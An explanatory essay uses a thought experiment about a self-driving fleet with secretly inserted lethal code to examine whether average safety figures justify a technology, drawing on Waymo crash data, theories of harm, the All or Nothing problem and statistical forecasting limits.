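# A safe system with deliberately inserted harmful code: what average safety figures can and cannot justify

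## The thought experiment and the reasoning it tests

The safe system with deliberately inserted harmful code is a thought experiment in ethics. It concerns a technology that causes far fewer deaths than whatever it replaces, although its designer has secretly added code that kills people on rare occasions. A common way of judging new technology is to compare its overall rate of harm with the rate under existing arrangements and favour the lower one, which can be called aggregate-statistics reasoning. People mostly apply this reasoning to systems whose remaining harms are accidents, and the thought experiment tests whether it still holds when some of the harm is deliberate. The case has no known canonical source.

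In the thought experiment, a company runs a large fleet of self-driving cars that kill about one sixth as many people per mile as human drivers do. Half of these deaths come from ordinary accidents, and the other half happen because the designer wrote a routine that makes a car crash and kill someone about once every billion miles. The routine serves no safety purpose, and removing it would prevent those crashes without otherwise changing how the cars drive. The designer has told nobody about it, and the victims are whoever happens to be in the way. Somebody then finds the code and has to decide what to think of the fleet.

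The table compares four hypothetical systems with human driving to make the case easier to analyze. Its last column assumes 100 billion miles of driving a year, about 3 percent of what Americans drive.

| System | Source of the deaths | Deaths per billion miles | Deaths per year at 100 billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving | Ordinary crashes | 12 | 1,200 |
| System A | Accidents nobody knows how to prevent | 2 | 200 |
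| System B | 1 accidental, 1 from code inserted to cause crashes | 2 | 200 |
| System C | System B with the inserted code removed | 1 | 100 |
| System D | 1 accidental, 1 from a bug the designer knows of, could fix at no cost, and leaves in | 2 | 200 |

The human figure of 12 deaths per billion miles, unlike the others, is close to a real one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reports deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives 1.19 for 2024 and 1.10 for 2025, or 11.9 and 11.0 per billion. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects 9.9 per billion for the first quarter of 2026. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the National Safety Council, a nonprofit that makes its own estimates, gives 11.2 per billion for that half-year. So 12 now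 slightly overstates the death rate for human drivers. The argument still holds, because System B would cut deaths by four fifths even compared with 9.9.

Systems A and B have the same death toll but differ in two ways. Nobody knows how to prevent System A's deaths, whereas half of System B's are preventable and result from code that someone inserted deliberately. System D helps separate these differences. Its second death is as preventable as System B's, and the designer knows about it, but the bug was a mistake. Someone who thinks System B is worse than System D must be reacting to the purpose behind the code, or to what the designer might do next given that purpose.

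### The argument and the resistance to it

Applied to System B, aggregate-statistics reasoning is a short argument:

1. People should judge a system only by its expected harm.
2. System B causes less expected harm than human driving.
3. So people should accept System B.

Expected harm is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. If deaths are the only harm that counts, it is the expected number of deaths, which in the example is 200 a year with System B and 1,200 with human drivers.

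The first premise has a serious argument behind it. A pedestrian killed by a drunk driver is just as dead as one killed by a malicious program. If rejecting System B really does put human drivers back on those roads, 1,000 more people will die every year, and the fact that nobody intended their deaths is a weak justification to offer people who would otherwise have lived.

Most people still resist the conclusion, for reasons that challenge different parts of the argument. Probably the most common reaction is that somebody should just remove the code. This objection is compatible with both premises but challenges the step to the conclusion, which assumes that a system is acceptable once it is safer than human driving. System C is also safer than human driving and kills half as many people as System B, so someone who cares only about expected harm has good reason to hold out for System C.

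Another objection is that the safety figure may be unreliable. A designer who hid one lethal routine may have hidden another, or may make the first one run more often. In that case, the figure of 2 deaths per billion miles describes the past but is a poor forecast. This objection challenges premise 2, and a defender of aggregate-statistics reasoning can accept it without giving up any part of their position, because expected harm concerns what will happen.

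The only serious objections to Premise 1 come from people who accept all the figures, both now and for the future. Some think the designer is murdering about two people a week in the 100-billion-mile fleet, and that this is different from failing to prevent accidents. Others care less about the designer's state of mind than about the people on the road, who never agreed to carry this risk so that somebody else could be safer. A death rate doesn't measure intent or consent.

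Swapping System A for System B quickly separates these reactions from plain discomfort with machines that kill. Anyone who would accept System A but refuse System B cannot be objecting to the size of the death toll and needs to give another reason.

### The same reasoning about real robotaxis

Premise 1 reflects an argument that people actually make. In 2016 a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, drove under a truck trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. When a reporter asked Elon Musk why Tesla had not disclosed the crash sooner, Musk answered that Autopilot, if universally available, would have saved about half of the more than one million people who die on the world's roads each year, and told the reporter to "do the bloody math". The philosopher Patrick Lin responded to the exchange that year in *Tesla Autopilot Crash*, agreeing that numbers matter but objecting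 that they leave out who dies. Lin argued that a driver watching the road would have seen the truck and braked or swerved, so the man in the Tesla would have lived.

More recent versions concern robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, and above all Waymo, the Alphabet company that dominates the American debate. Schneier's December 2025 blog post *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon's argument in the *New York Times* that there is a public-health imperative to expand driverless cars quickly. The neurosurgeon compared the case to a drug trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. The technology trade group NetChoice came close to stating premise 1 when it defended Waymo's record after a recall over cars that drove past stopped school buses. It wrote that "The question that matters is whether these vehicles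 are safer than human drivers". Futurism's *Waymo CEO Says Society Is Ready for One of Its Cars to Kill Someone* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company expects one of its cars to cause a death eventually, and that society will accept it. Mawakana added that society should hold companies to a high bar on safety.

The numbers behind such statements are strong. By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and the company publishes these comparisons:

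| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

In the top row, about 3 crashes happened where the benchmark predicts about 58, a gap of 55. In a post of 24 September 2026, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury. To get that number, it subtracted the injury crashes that happened from the number the benchmark predicts, and assumed one injured person for each crash in the difference.

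To get these figures, Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires operators of automated cars to file, and counts every crash, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the injury crashes that are never reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates at about 32 percent. It makes no such adjustment for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. The comparison does not correct for time of day, and it gives no separate figure for deaths because Waymo acknowledges that its cars have not driven far enough to produce one.

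The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, provided outside confirmation in July 2026. It reviewed the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and trivial scrapes, and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 for Waymo's driverless cars over about 50 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that this is 68 percent below the human rate in the same places, and that the reduction in injury crashes was 81 percent, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. Results varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS also warned that federal data are too poor to monitor a large expansion. Operators don't have to disclose their mileage,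 and Waymo is the only one that does.

Half a year earlier, the evidence had seemed more open to dispute. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) reported the doubts of several independent researchers for Bloomberg. One of them, Matthew Raifman of Berkeley, pointed out that Waymo had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, which is worse than the American average of about one death for every 80 million miles driven.

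The sum mixes two units, as a reply in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* explained. The human figure is deaths divided by the miles driven by all vehicles. The Waymo figure counts every fatal crash involving a Waymo, which makes any single fleet look more dangerous because fatal crashes often involve several vehicles. Measured by involvement, human-driven vehicles travel about 56 million miles per fatal crash and Waymos about 64 million. In one of the two Waymo crashes, a speeding driver hit a Waymo that was stopped in a queue at a traffic light. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then struck and killed the rider. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, splits each death among the vehicles in the crash, which leaves Waymo with 0.47 of a death. The same attribution problem arises in a Dallas case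 from August 2026. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes the crash, which would count as one Waymo involvement although another car struck the man first.

Both camps accept that a handful of deaths is too few to settle anything. But The Argument has the stronger case on crashes and injuries, where the sample is large, because sparse data on deaths are no reason to doubt plentiful data on injuries. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan, another of Zipper's experts, complained that he had seen no unbiased analysis. IIHS has since partly supplied one, though it relies in part on mileage data from Waymo.

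A better objection is that robotaxis are often empty. Koopman told Zipper that about half of Waymo's California mileage has no passenger aboard, and an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured this effect for driverless cars generally. Among the crashes it compared, 66 percent of those with human-driven vehicles injured someone, against 28 percent of those with driverless vehicles. With a passenger in the driverless car the figure rose to 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the apparent gap in severity. The comparison covers only how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes are down by as much as injury crashes. Empty cars do lower the harm per mile, which is all that matters for premise 1, but that reduction is poor evidence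 of skilful driving.

Jang's data also bear on Lin's old point about who dies. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, roughly a fifth to a half as large. Waymo's breakdown is just as uneven, with 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48 percent fewer in which one vehicle rear-ends another. The people who still get hurt are therefore not a random sample of those who would have been hurt with human drivers. This does not imply that anyone is worse off, since Waymo's count is below the benchmark in every category it lists.

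Other doubts concern how widely the safety record applies. Liu noted that most of the miles were on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Koopman would "reset the odometer" after each major software update, because a fleet's past record provides little evidence about code it was not running. A rate per mile also doesn't account for changes in the number of miles driven. Zipper calculates that if driverless cars were 20 percent safer and people drove 30 percent more, crashes would rise by 4 percent. This is unlikely at Waymo's reported rates, because the cars would have to drive more than five times the miles they replaced before injury crashes rose. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects to the argument's unstated rule that beating human drivers is good enough.

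By late 2026, there is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same city streets. But no robotaxi fleet has a reliable death rate like those the table gives for Systems A to D, and Koopman thinks a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles. The thought experiment assumes reliable death rates, which robotaxi companies are still trying to establish.

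Regulators have acted on particular faults in a fleet with a good average. In November 2026 California labelled Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, so this case counts less directly against reasoning from aggregate statistics. A clearer example is NHTSA's investigation into whether the 2025 recall stopped the cars from running school bus stop signs (Chen 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). The agency can investigate this without believing that Waymo is more dangerous than human drivers. The fault has something in common with System D's bug, with the important difference that Waymo tried to fix it.

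The medical comparison can support either side. Schneier set the neurosurgeon's argument beside one from a writer with a forthcoming book on driverless cars, who wrote that a drug company cannot excuse deaths in a cancer trial by saying that people die of cancer anyway. Several of the blog's readers replied that trials work very much like that, because patients die in both groups and the investigators look at which group is doing worse. The readers are right about ordinary trials. But if the manufacturer had deliberately poisoned one capsule in every hundred thousand, the investigators would almost certainly consider that a problem without first comparing the groups.

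### Details that change the case

The verdict on System B depends on the details of the story. In the basic version the code is secret, and while it stays secret System B looks exactly like System A. Both have 2 deaths per billion miles, and even a complete table of outcomes such as Waymo's would not show why a piece of code exists. If the designer published the routine, passengers could avoid System B, and those who rode anyway would know about the code. Under premise 1, publication matters only to the extent that it changes the number of deaths, though many people would think it matters more than that.

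The victims in the basic version are random. If the routine instead targeted a list of 1,000 people and killed 100 of them in a year, the fleet's average safety would be the same. But each person on the list would have a one in ten chance of being killed that year, far higher than the risk human drivers ever posed, so the average would give them no reason to feel safe.

It also matters that the harmful code can be removed without making the driving worse, which leaves System C. If the code were so entangled with the rest of the software that removing it would ruin the driving, System C would not be an option, and the choice would be between System B and human drivers. The aggregate argument is strongest in that case.

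Finally, the answer depends on who is judging. The designer could delete the routine immediately, so they cannot claim that human driving is the only alternative. A passenger who learns of the code can only choose whether to ride or travel some other way, and if they considered only their own risk, they might reasonably ride. A regulator can ban the cars, leave them alone, or order the company to remove the code and keep the cars running. Because the third option is available, the regulator has little excuse for comparing System B only with human driving.

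## Which alternative the system should be compared with

Whether a system is safer depends on what it is compared with. At 100 billion miles a year, System B causes 1,000 fewer deaths a year than human driving (1,200 minus 200) and 100 more than System C (200 minus 100). Both figures are correct, but they bear on different decisions. The comparison with human driving is needed to decide whether the cars should be on the road at all, and the comparison with System C is needed to decide whether the lethal routine should stay in the software.

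The net figure of 1,000 lives saved a year, which the company would prefer to quote, combines two things the designer did. The driving software alone would save 1,100 lives a year, and the inserted routine kills 100 people. Similarly, a surgeon who saves eleven patients and poisons another has a net record of ten lives saved, but nobody would cite that record to defend the poisoning.

### Whom the inserted code harms

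To determine which people are worse off, which death tolls don't show, philosophers usually turn to the counterfactual comparative account of harm. Hanna's *Harm* (2015) defines an event as overall harmful for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur. That world is the situation without the event that is otherwise most like the real one. Accounts of this type are still dominant, according to the abstract of LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), which raises a new objection to them.

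Suppose the routine kills a cyclist, Ana, on a quiet street. Without the routine, the car would have passed her safely. Without the fleet, she would almost certainly have been safe too. If the fleet's 100 billion miles serve about 10 million people, or 3 percent of the US population, human drivers would kill roughly 1 in 8,000 of them in a year. The routine therefore harmed Ana, and the company's decision to launch the fleet very probably did too.

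Suppose the routine kills a pedestrian, Ben, at a crossing where a drunk driver would probably have killed him that same evening if people still did the driving. The launch probably did Ben no overall harm, because he would have died anyway. But the routine did harm him, because he would have crossed safely in front of the same car without it. The company could truthfully tell Ben's family that the launch left him no worse off, but this would not answer a complaint about the routine.

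Because the routine picks its victims at random, nearly all of them, like Ana, would have survived under human driving. So would most of the people who die in System A's accidents. Launching either fleet therefore harms about 200 people a year and saves about 1,200 others, which gives the familiar net figure of 1,000. Since the launch does about the same harm in both cases, that harm can't explain why System B seems worse than System A, but the harm done by the routine can, because System A has no such routine.

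The account runs into trouble if Ben would have died even without the routine, say because his heart was about to fail. It then implies that the routine did him no overall harm, which many philosophers find hard to believe. In a standard example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Hanna replies that an event can be harmful in one respect without being harmful overall, as invasive surgery is when it saves a patient's life. On this view, the heart attack harms Batman in one respect because it belongs to a group of events that together deprive him of his future. Whether or not this reply succeeds, such coincidences are so rare that the routine still harms very nearly 100 people a year.

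A bigger difficulty is that what would otherwise have happened depends partly on the designer's own plans. Hanna discusses a case in which Knight chokes Phil but would have dismembered him if he had not been using anger-management techniques. On the simple account, the choking is good for Phil. A designer could defend the harmful routine in the same way, by saying that they would otherwise have written one that killed more people, including everyone the actual routine kills.

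Hanna's solution is to treat free acts differently from other events. We should compare a free act with the closest world in which the agent doesn't freely do anything of that type, and the agent's most fundamental intention determines the type. Knight fundamentally intends to hurt Phil, so the right comparison is with a world where Knight doesn't try to hurt him at all. This assumes that people who act freely could have acted otherwise, which Hanna accepts is controversial. The same reasoning rules out the designer's worse routine as the comparison. It uses the designer's intention only to identify the alternative.

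Hanna's rule may not rule out another excuse. Suppose the designer says, truthfully, that without the routine they would never have bothered to build the cars. Building nothing isn't an attempt to kill anyone, so the rule doesn't exclude it as an alternative. The closest world without the routine may then be one with human drivers, in which case Ben would have no complaint even about the routine.

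One way to block this excuse is to choose the comparison openly instead of asking what the designer would have done. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) propose that an event harms someone when it causes an outcome worse than a default, and they accept that people may disagree about the default. In one of their examples, a hospital uses software that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors. The software misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what would probably have happened if a doctor had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the software is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy.

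The hospital's reply is a reasonable defence of System A, whose remaining deaths nobody knows how to prevent. System B's company can't use the same defence, because keeping the routine isn't the best policy available. It could only insist on comparing the system with a different default. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), by Richens, Beard and Thompson, notes that the usual wording of the comparative account suggests a comparison with the agent taking no action, and argues that a chosen default action or policy is more natural. If the default is that the designer does nothing, System B appears to save lives. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, similarly argues that only some alternatives are relevant to a given question about harm. When the question is whether to include the routine, the obvious alternative is the same car without it.

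### The All or Nothing Problem

The designer who says they need not have built anything has a point. Developing a self-driving car takes years of work and a great deal of money, and few people think any particular engineer has a duty to do it. If the designer was free to save nobody, it may seem odd to blame them for saving 1,000 people a year when they could have saved 1,100.

Joe Horton's paper "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017) is about a puzzle with this structure. A collapsing building is about to crush two children. A bystander can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing both arms, or save both children by sacrificing both arms. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, reconstructs Horton's reasoning, which goes like this:

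1. The bystander may do nothing, because saving anyone means losing both arms.
2. It is wrong to save only one child, because saving both costs no more.
3. If one option is permissible and another is wrong, a person ought to choose the permissible option over the wrong one.
4. So the bystander ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

Each premise is plausible, but the conclusion is dreadful. It implies that a bystander who dislikes one of the children, and is only going to save the other, should let both die. Derek Parfit had described similar cases since the early 1980s, using a stranger's two arms instead of two children. Parfit (1996) wrote that saving only one arm might still be heroic but would also be "perverse".

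The designer can build nothing, System B or System C. Building nothing is permissible, assuming nobody has to spend years on such a project. Building System B is wrong because System C takes no more work and kills half as many people, which makes 100 of System B's deaths each year unnecessary. It follows that the designer ought to build nothing rather than System B, even though building nothing means 1,000 more deaths a year.

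The designer's case matches Horton's in an important way, because nobody on the road loses by the switch from System B to System C. System C protects everybody that System B protects, and also the 100 people the routine would have killed. McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, calls a failure to help in such cases gratuitous. He contrasts these cases with ordinary charity, where moving a donation to a more effective cause is worse for the people, or the dogs, that the original cause would have helped.

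Horton's bystander only fails to save a child, whereas System B kills people. In *Whether and Where to Give*, Pummer argues that it can be wrong to give to a less effective charity even when it would not be wrong to give nothing, but he explicitly assumes that none of the charities causes harm or infringes rights. System D fits the puzzle somewhat better, because its designer leaves a fault alone instead of creating one on purpose.

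### Ways out of the problem

An act consequentialist, who thinks people must always do whatever has the best outcome, avoids the problem by rejecting the first premise. On this view, the bystander has to save both children, and the designer has to build System C. If they refuse, the next best thing is to save one child or build System B. But this morality is very demanding, because it requires people to sacrifice their arms for strangers.

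Horton also rejects the first premise, but only for people who are willing to make the sacrifice. A bystander who is willing to lose both arms for one child can't use that loss as an excuse for abandoning the other, so they ought to save both. If they aren't going to save both, they ought to save one. Likewise, a designer who is willing to do the years of work System B takes ought to build System C, and building System B is still better than building nothing.

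Pummer raises two difficulties for this solution. The first, which Horton acknowledges, is that nobody would ever go beyond their duty, because anyone who makes a sacrifice was willing to make it and was therefore obliged to. The second is that if two people both keep their arms and let the children die, only the one who had been willing to help acts wrongly. It would be odd if selfish people had less demanding obligations. The designer's version has the same problem, since an engineer who wanted to build safe cars and then gave up would have done wrong, while one who never cared would not have.

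McMahan thinks the deciding factor is whether the person has already made the sacrifice that helping requires. He uses Shelly Kagan's example of someone who enters a burning building, finds a child and a caged bird, and can carry only one. The rescuer didn't have to go in, but once they have taken that risk, saving the child requires no further sacrifice, so leaving with the bird is wrong.

This explanation suits software particularly well. By the time the fleet is running, the designer has already done years of work, and deleting the routine is trivial by comparison. The designer was once free to build nothing, but that does not excuse leaving the routine in now. McMahan also observes that when a rescuer can save two people one after the other, saving the first is permissible because the rescuer can still save the second. Similarly, after launching System B, the company can still switch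 to System C for as long as it can update the cars.

The explanation has a consequence that McMahan accepts but finds counterintuitive. If the child and the bird are near different entrances and there is time to use only one, the rescuer has to choose before taking the risk, and the duty to save the child disappears. Rescues that allow only a single act also pose a problem. McMahan imagines a racist who can save a white person alone, or a white person and a black person together, at the same great cost. Saving only the white person is clearly wrong, but McMahan can't believe that morality forbids it if the alternative is that both die. The suggested answer is that some acts are wrong without being impermissible. McMahan isn't sure this is coherent, and Pummer has trouble seeing how it could be.

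Pummer's own solution keeps the first two premises and rejects the third. To show why, Pummer describes someone who can press one button to save a hundred children, or a second button to save the same hundred and also another child's foot. Whoever presses either button falls into a pit of red-hot coals, so they may refuse to press anything. If they do press one, it is wrong to choose the first and let a child lose a foot for no reason. But it would be absurd to conclude that someone who won't save the foot must let the hundred children die.

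Pummer replaces the third premise with conditional permissions. The bystander ought to save both children or neither, but if they aren't going to save both, they may save one or neither. Likewise, the designer ought to build System C or nothing, but if they aren't going to build System C, they may build System B or nothing. This doesn't make System B permissible in the ordinary sense, just as gentle murder isn't permissible merely because someone who is going to commit murder ought to do it gently.

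Pummer later found a flaw in the principle behind this. In a case from Muñoz and Pummer's *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation*, pressing either of two buttons makes an innocent woman lose her legs. One of the buttons also makes the person pressing it lose their own legs, but saves a third person's life. Pressing either is wrong. But the 2019 principle implies that anyone who is going to press a button must press the one that makes them lose their legs, which seems far too demanding. Under the revised principle, a remaining option is conditionally permissible if the justification for choosing it can outweigh the moral pressure to choose each of the others, taken one at a time.

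The revision matters for System B because it allows for reasons against killing. If the designer isn't going to build System C, the remaining choice is between killing 100 people with the routine while saving 1,100 others, and doing neither. Anyone who thinks the reason against killing is strong enough will deny that the designer has even a conditional permission to build System B. A conditional permission is easier to defend for System D.

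Other critics doubt the whole approach. Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, objects that the approach treats doing the most good as the default and every departure from it as something to excuse, which is only a "half-hearted" rejection of consequentialism. The post *puzzling conditional obligations* (2021) argues that if complying with a conditional duty is positively good, that goodness seems to be a reason to get into a position where the duty applies. So if building System C is good because it saves 1,100 people a year, there is already a reason to start building. This objection does not apply to the duty to leave out the routine, because there is nothing good about building cars merely to leave a lethal routine out of them.

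Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, explains how a wrong option can be better than a permissible one. Reasons count in favour of an option, while prerogatives, such as the prerogative not to sacrifice one's own arms, only help to make an option permissible. Muñoz gives illustrative weights for the rescue case, which carry over to the designer:

| Rescue | Designer | Reasons | Prerogatives |
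|---|---|---|---|
| Save nobody | Build nothing | 1 | 10 |
| Save one | Build System B | 5 | 0 |
| Save two | Build System C | 10 | 0 |

An option is wrong if the reasons for some alternative outweigh its own reasons and prerogatives combined. Building nothing has a combined weight of 11, so the reasons for System C, which weigh 10, do not outweigh it. System B has a combined weight of only 5, so building it is wrong, even though there is more reason to build it than to build nothing. This seems the most natural way to describe a designer who refuses to build System C. But the weights stand in for judgements that people have to make separately, and they leave out any special objection to killing.

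These philosophers disagree about how System B compares with building nothing, but they mostly agree that it is wrong to save fewer people when saving more would require no sacrifice. The case against the routine rests on this second point.

### What each person can choose

The designer isn't the only person with a decision to make, and not everyone can choose System C.

| Who is choosing | Options | System B compared with the best alternative |
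|---|---|---|
| Designer | Human driving, System B, System C | 100 more deaths a year |
| Regulator that can order changes | Ban the cars, leave them alone, order the removal of the code | 100 more deaths a year, if the company would obey |
| Regulator that can only approve or ban | Human driving, System B | 1,000 fewer deaths a year |
| Passenger with no other transport | Human driver, System B | One sixth of the deaths per mile |

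A designer can't remove an alternative from the comparison by refusing to build it. Muñoz and Pummer argue that an option somebody refuses to take is still available, and that its availability can affect the other options. In their example, a guest who goes to a costume party in ordinary clothes disrespects the host if the guest could have worn a costume, even if the guest had firmly decided not to. Likewise, a designer who has ruled out System C could still have built it. American courts often apply a similar test to manufacturers by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm.

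Everyone except the designer has to take the designer's stubbornness as given. Suppose a regulator orders the company to remove the routine, and the company might withdraw its cars in protest. If it complies, 100 people will die in the next year. If it withdraws, 1,200 will die. Leaving System B alone would mean 200 deaths. The order therefore reduces expected deaths only if the chance that the company complies is above 10 in 11, or about 91 percent. A company with a profitable fleet would very likely comply, but a regulator who cares only about the death toll must still consider that it might not.

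A temporary ban would also cause about 83 extra deaths for each month that human drivers replaced System B. Once the cars returned as System C, they would save about 8 lives a month compared with System B, so it would take ten months to offset each month of the ban. If engineers could remove the code while the cars kept running, a ban would be hard to justify on these numbers. Both calculations assume that System B would continue to kill 200 people a year, but the discovery of a secret lethal routine is a reason to doubt that.

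If a passenger has no other transport, the fact that the harm is avoidable is a good reason to complain to the company, but not to refuse the ride. A large group of passengers might force the company to remove the code by boycotting it, so System C can be an option for passengers collectively even when no single passenger can choose it.

### Better roads and public transport

The options compared so far have all been cars. Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* argues that this is a mistake. In response to a dilemma about whether a driverless car should hit a cyclist who has run a red light or swerve into another vehicle, it points out that a protected bike lane would keep the car and the cyclist apart. It also suggests speed limiters, automatic emergency braking and a transport system that relies less on cars. It argues that people who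 settle for fewer deaths are considering needlessly few options, and that enough layers of protection could end road deaths entirely.

The article is right that current human driving has no special authority as a baseline. A city council choosing between subsidies for robotaxis and a new bus network shouldn't choose the robotaxis just because they are safer than the drivers on its existing roads. But many of these measures aren't really alternatives to System B. A city can build protected bike lanes and also have self-driving cars, and the routine would still be killing people in the cars that remained.

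The list also needs a limit. If the standard is zero deaths, every system fails, including System A, and the comparison no longer shows what is special about the inserted code. It seems sensible to hold an alternative against someone only if they could bring it about and could reasonably be expected to know about it. The complaint should also weaken if the alternative is more expensive or would take longer to arrive. This fits the rescue cases, where the loss of both arms excuses the bystander from saving anyone, but not from saving the second child once they save the first.

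System C is clearly an alternative for the designer. A bus network isn't, because a software designer can't build one. A bus network may well be an alternative for the city council, but it differs from System C in who would be harmed. The designer can delete the routine without anyone on the road having to die. If the council chose buses, some people would probably die in bus crashes who would have been safe with robotaxis, so the council would be trading some victims for others.

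### How much avoidability explains

Even if nobody could ever find out why the designer wrote the routine, it would still kill 100 people a year for no benefit, and a consequentialist can condemn it for that alone.

Consequentialists also have to reject the rule that any system safer than human driving is good enough. Muñoz criticizes a general version of that rule, which makes an option permissible if it is better than some baseline. On that version, if saving neither of two children is permissible, so is saving one and pointlessly abandoning the other. Likewise, the rule for cars would approve a fleet with 100 accidental deaths a year and a routine that deliberately killed 1,000 people, because 1,100 deaths is still fewer than human driving causes.

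Avoidability also explains why System A is more acceptable than System B, but it counts almost as much against System D as against System B. System B's designer has slightly less excuse, because leaving the routine out would have taken less work than writing it. Few people who find System B more disturbing than System D do so for that reason.

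## What a known intention says about future harm

A more likely reason why System B disturbs people more than System D is that they fear what System B's designer might do next. They can have this fear without thinking that deliberate killing is worse than other killing. They fear that the fleet's past rate of 2 deaths per billion miles will be a poor forecast. A past rate predicts future harm only if whatever caused the deaths keeps operating in the same way. This is often reasonable to assume about accidents, but harder to defend when half of the deaths happen because one person intended them.

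### When a past rate is a good forecast

The sameness that a forecast needs is called exchangeability. A sequence of events is exchangeable if reordering the events leaves the probability of the sequence unchanged. If the outcome of every mile from last year and next year were written on a card, either "death" or "no death", and nobody had any reason to expect more death cards in one year than in the other, last year's cards would be a fair sample of the whole deck. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who regards the miles as an exchangeable sequence that can continue indefinitely can reason as if they shared one unknown death rate, and can use the record to estimate it.

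An average safety figure also depends on which miles are counted. Statisticians call this the choice of reference class, and the data alone can't settle it. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, includes motorcycles in its benchmark for human drivers, partly because some motorcyclists might eventually switch to driverless cars. Motorcycle riders die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile, so leaving them out would have made human drivers look safer and set a higher standard for driverless cars.

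System B's miles belong to more than one reference class. They are driven by a fleet with a long, excellent record, and also by software whose author secretly made it kill people. Nobody has comparable data on software of that kind.

Even innocent changes make an old record less useful. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a self-driving car that has driven safely through a winter and is about to drive in the same city in summer. The software stays the same, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous. In the paper's numerical example, 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure add about as much confidence as 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, and the assessor's starting assumptions limit the total. An assessor who has found a lethal routine has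 much less reason to be 90 percent confident that next year will be no more dangerous.

### The rule of three

If the death rate is constant, statisticians can estimate an upper limit for it even from a record with no deaths. Suppose every mile carries the same small chance *p* of a death, independently of the others. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3. So if a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence that its death rate per mile is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

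The 95 percent describes how often the method works, not the probability that this particular fleet's rate is below the limit. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact limits for repeated trials: 29 trials without a failure put the failure rate below 1 in 10, 299 put it below 1 in 100, and 2,995 put it below 1 in 1,000. These limits hold only if the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the system will operate. A reported failure rate of zero is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of trials and how the testers chose them. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes this point about AI companies' published test results.

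For one billion miles without a death, the limit is 3 deaths per billion miles, a quarter of the human figure of 12. A fleet would need only 250 million miles without a death to show that it is safer than human drivers. System B, like System A, would have about a 61 percent chance of driving that far without killing anyone, and about a 14 percent chance of doing so for the full billion. A fleet with a lethal routine could therefore easily pass such a test, and the result would be correct, because System B is safer than human drivers as long as its rate stays at 2.

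Kalra and Paddock used the same formula to estimate how many miles of driving it would take to show that driverless cars are safe. Their benchmark was the American traffic death rate in 2013, 10.9 deaths per billion miles. The last column of the table assumes 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour.

| What the test should show, with 95 percent confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries | Time needed for deaths |
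|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 12.5 years |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 400 years |
| The rate is 20 percent below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 500 years |

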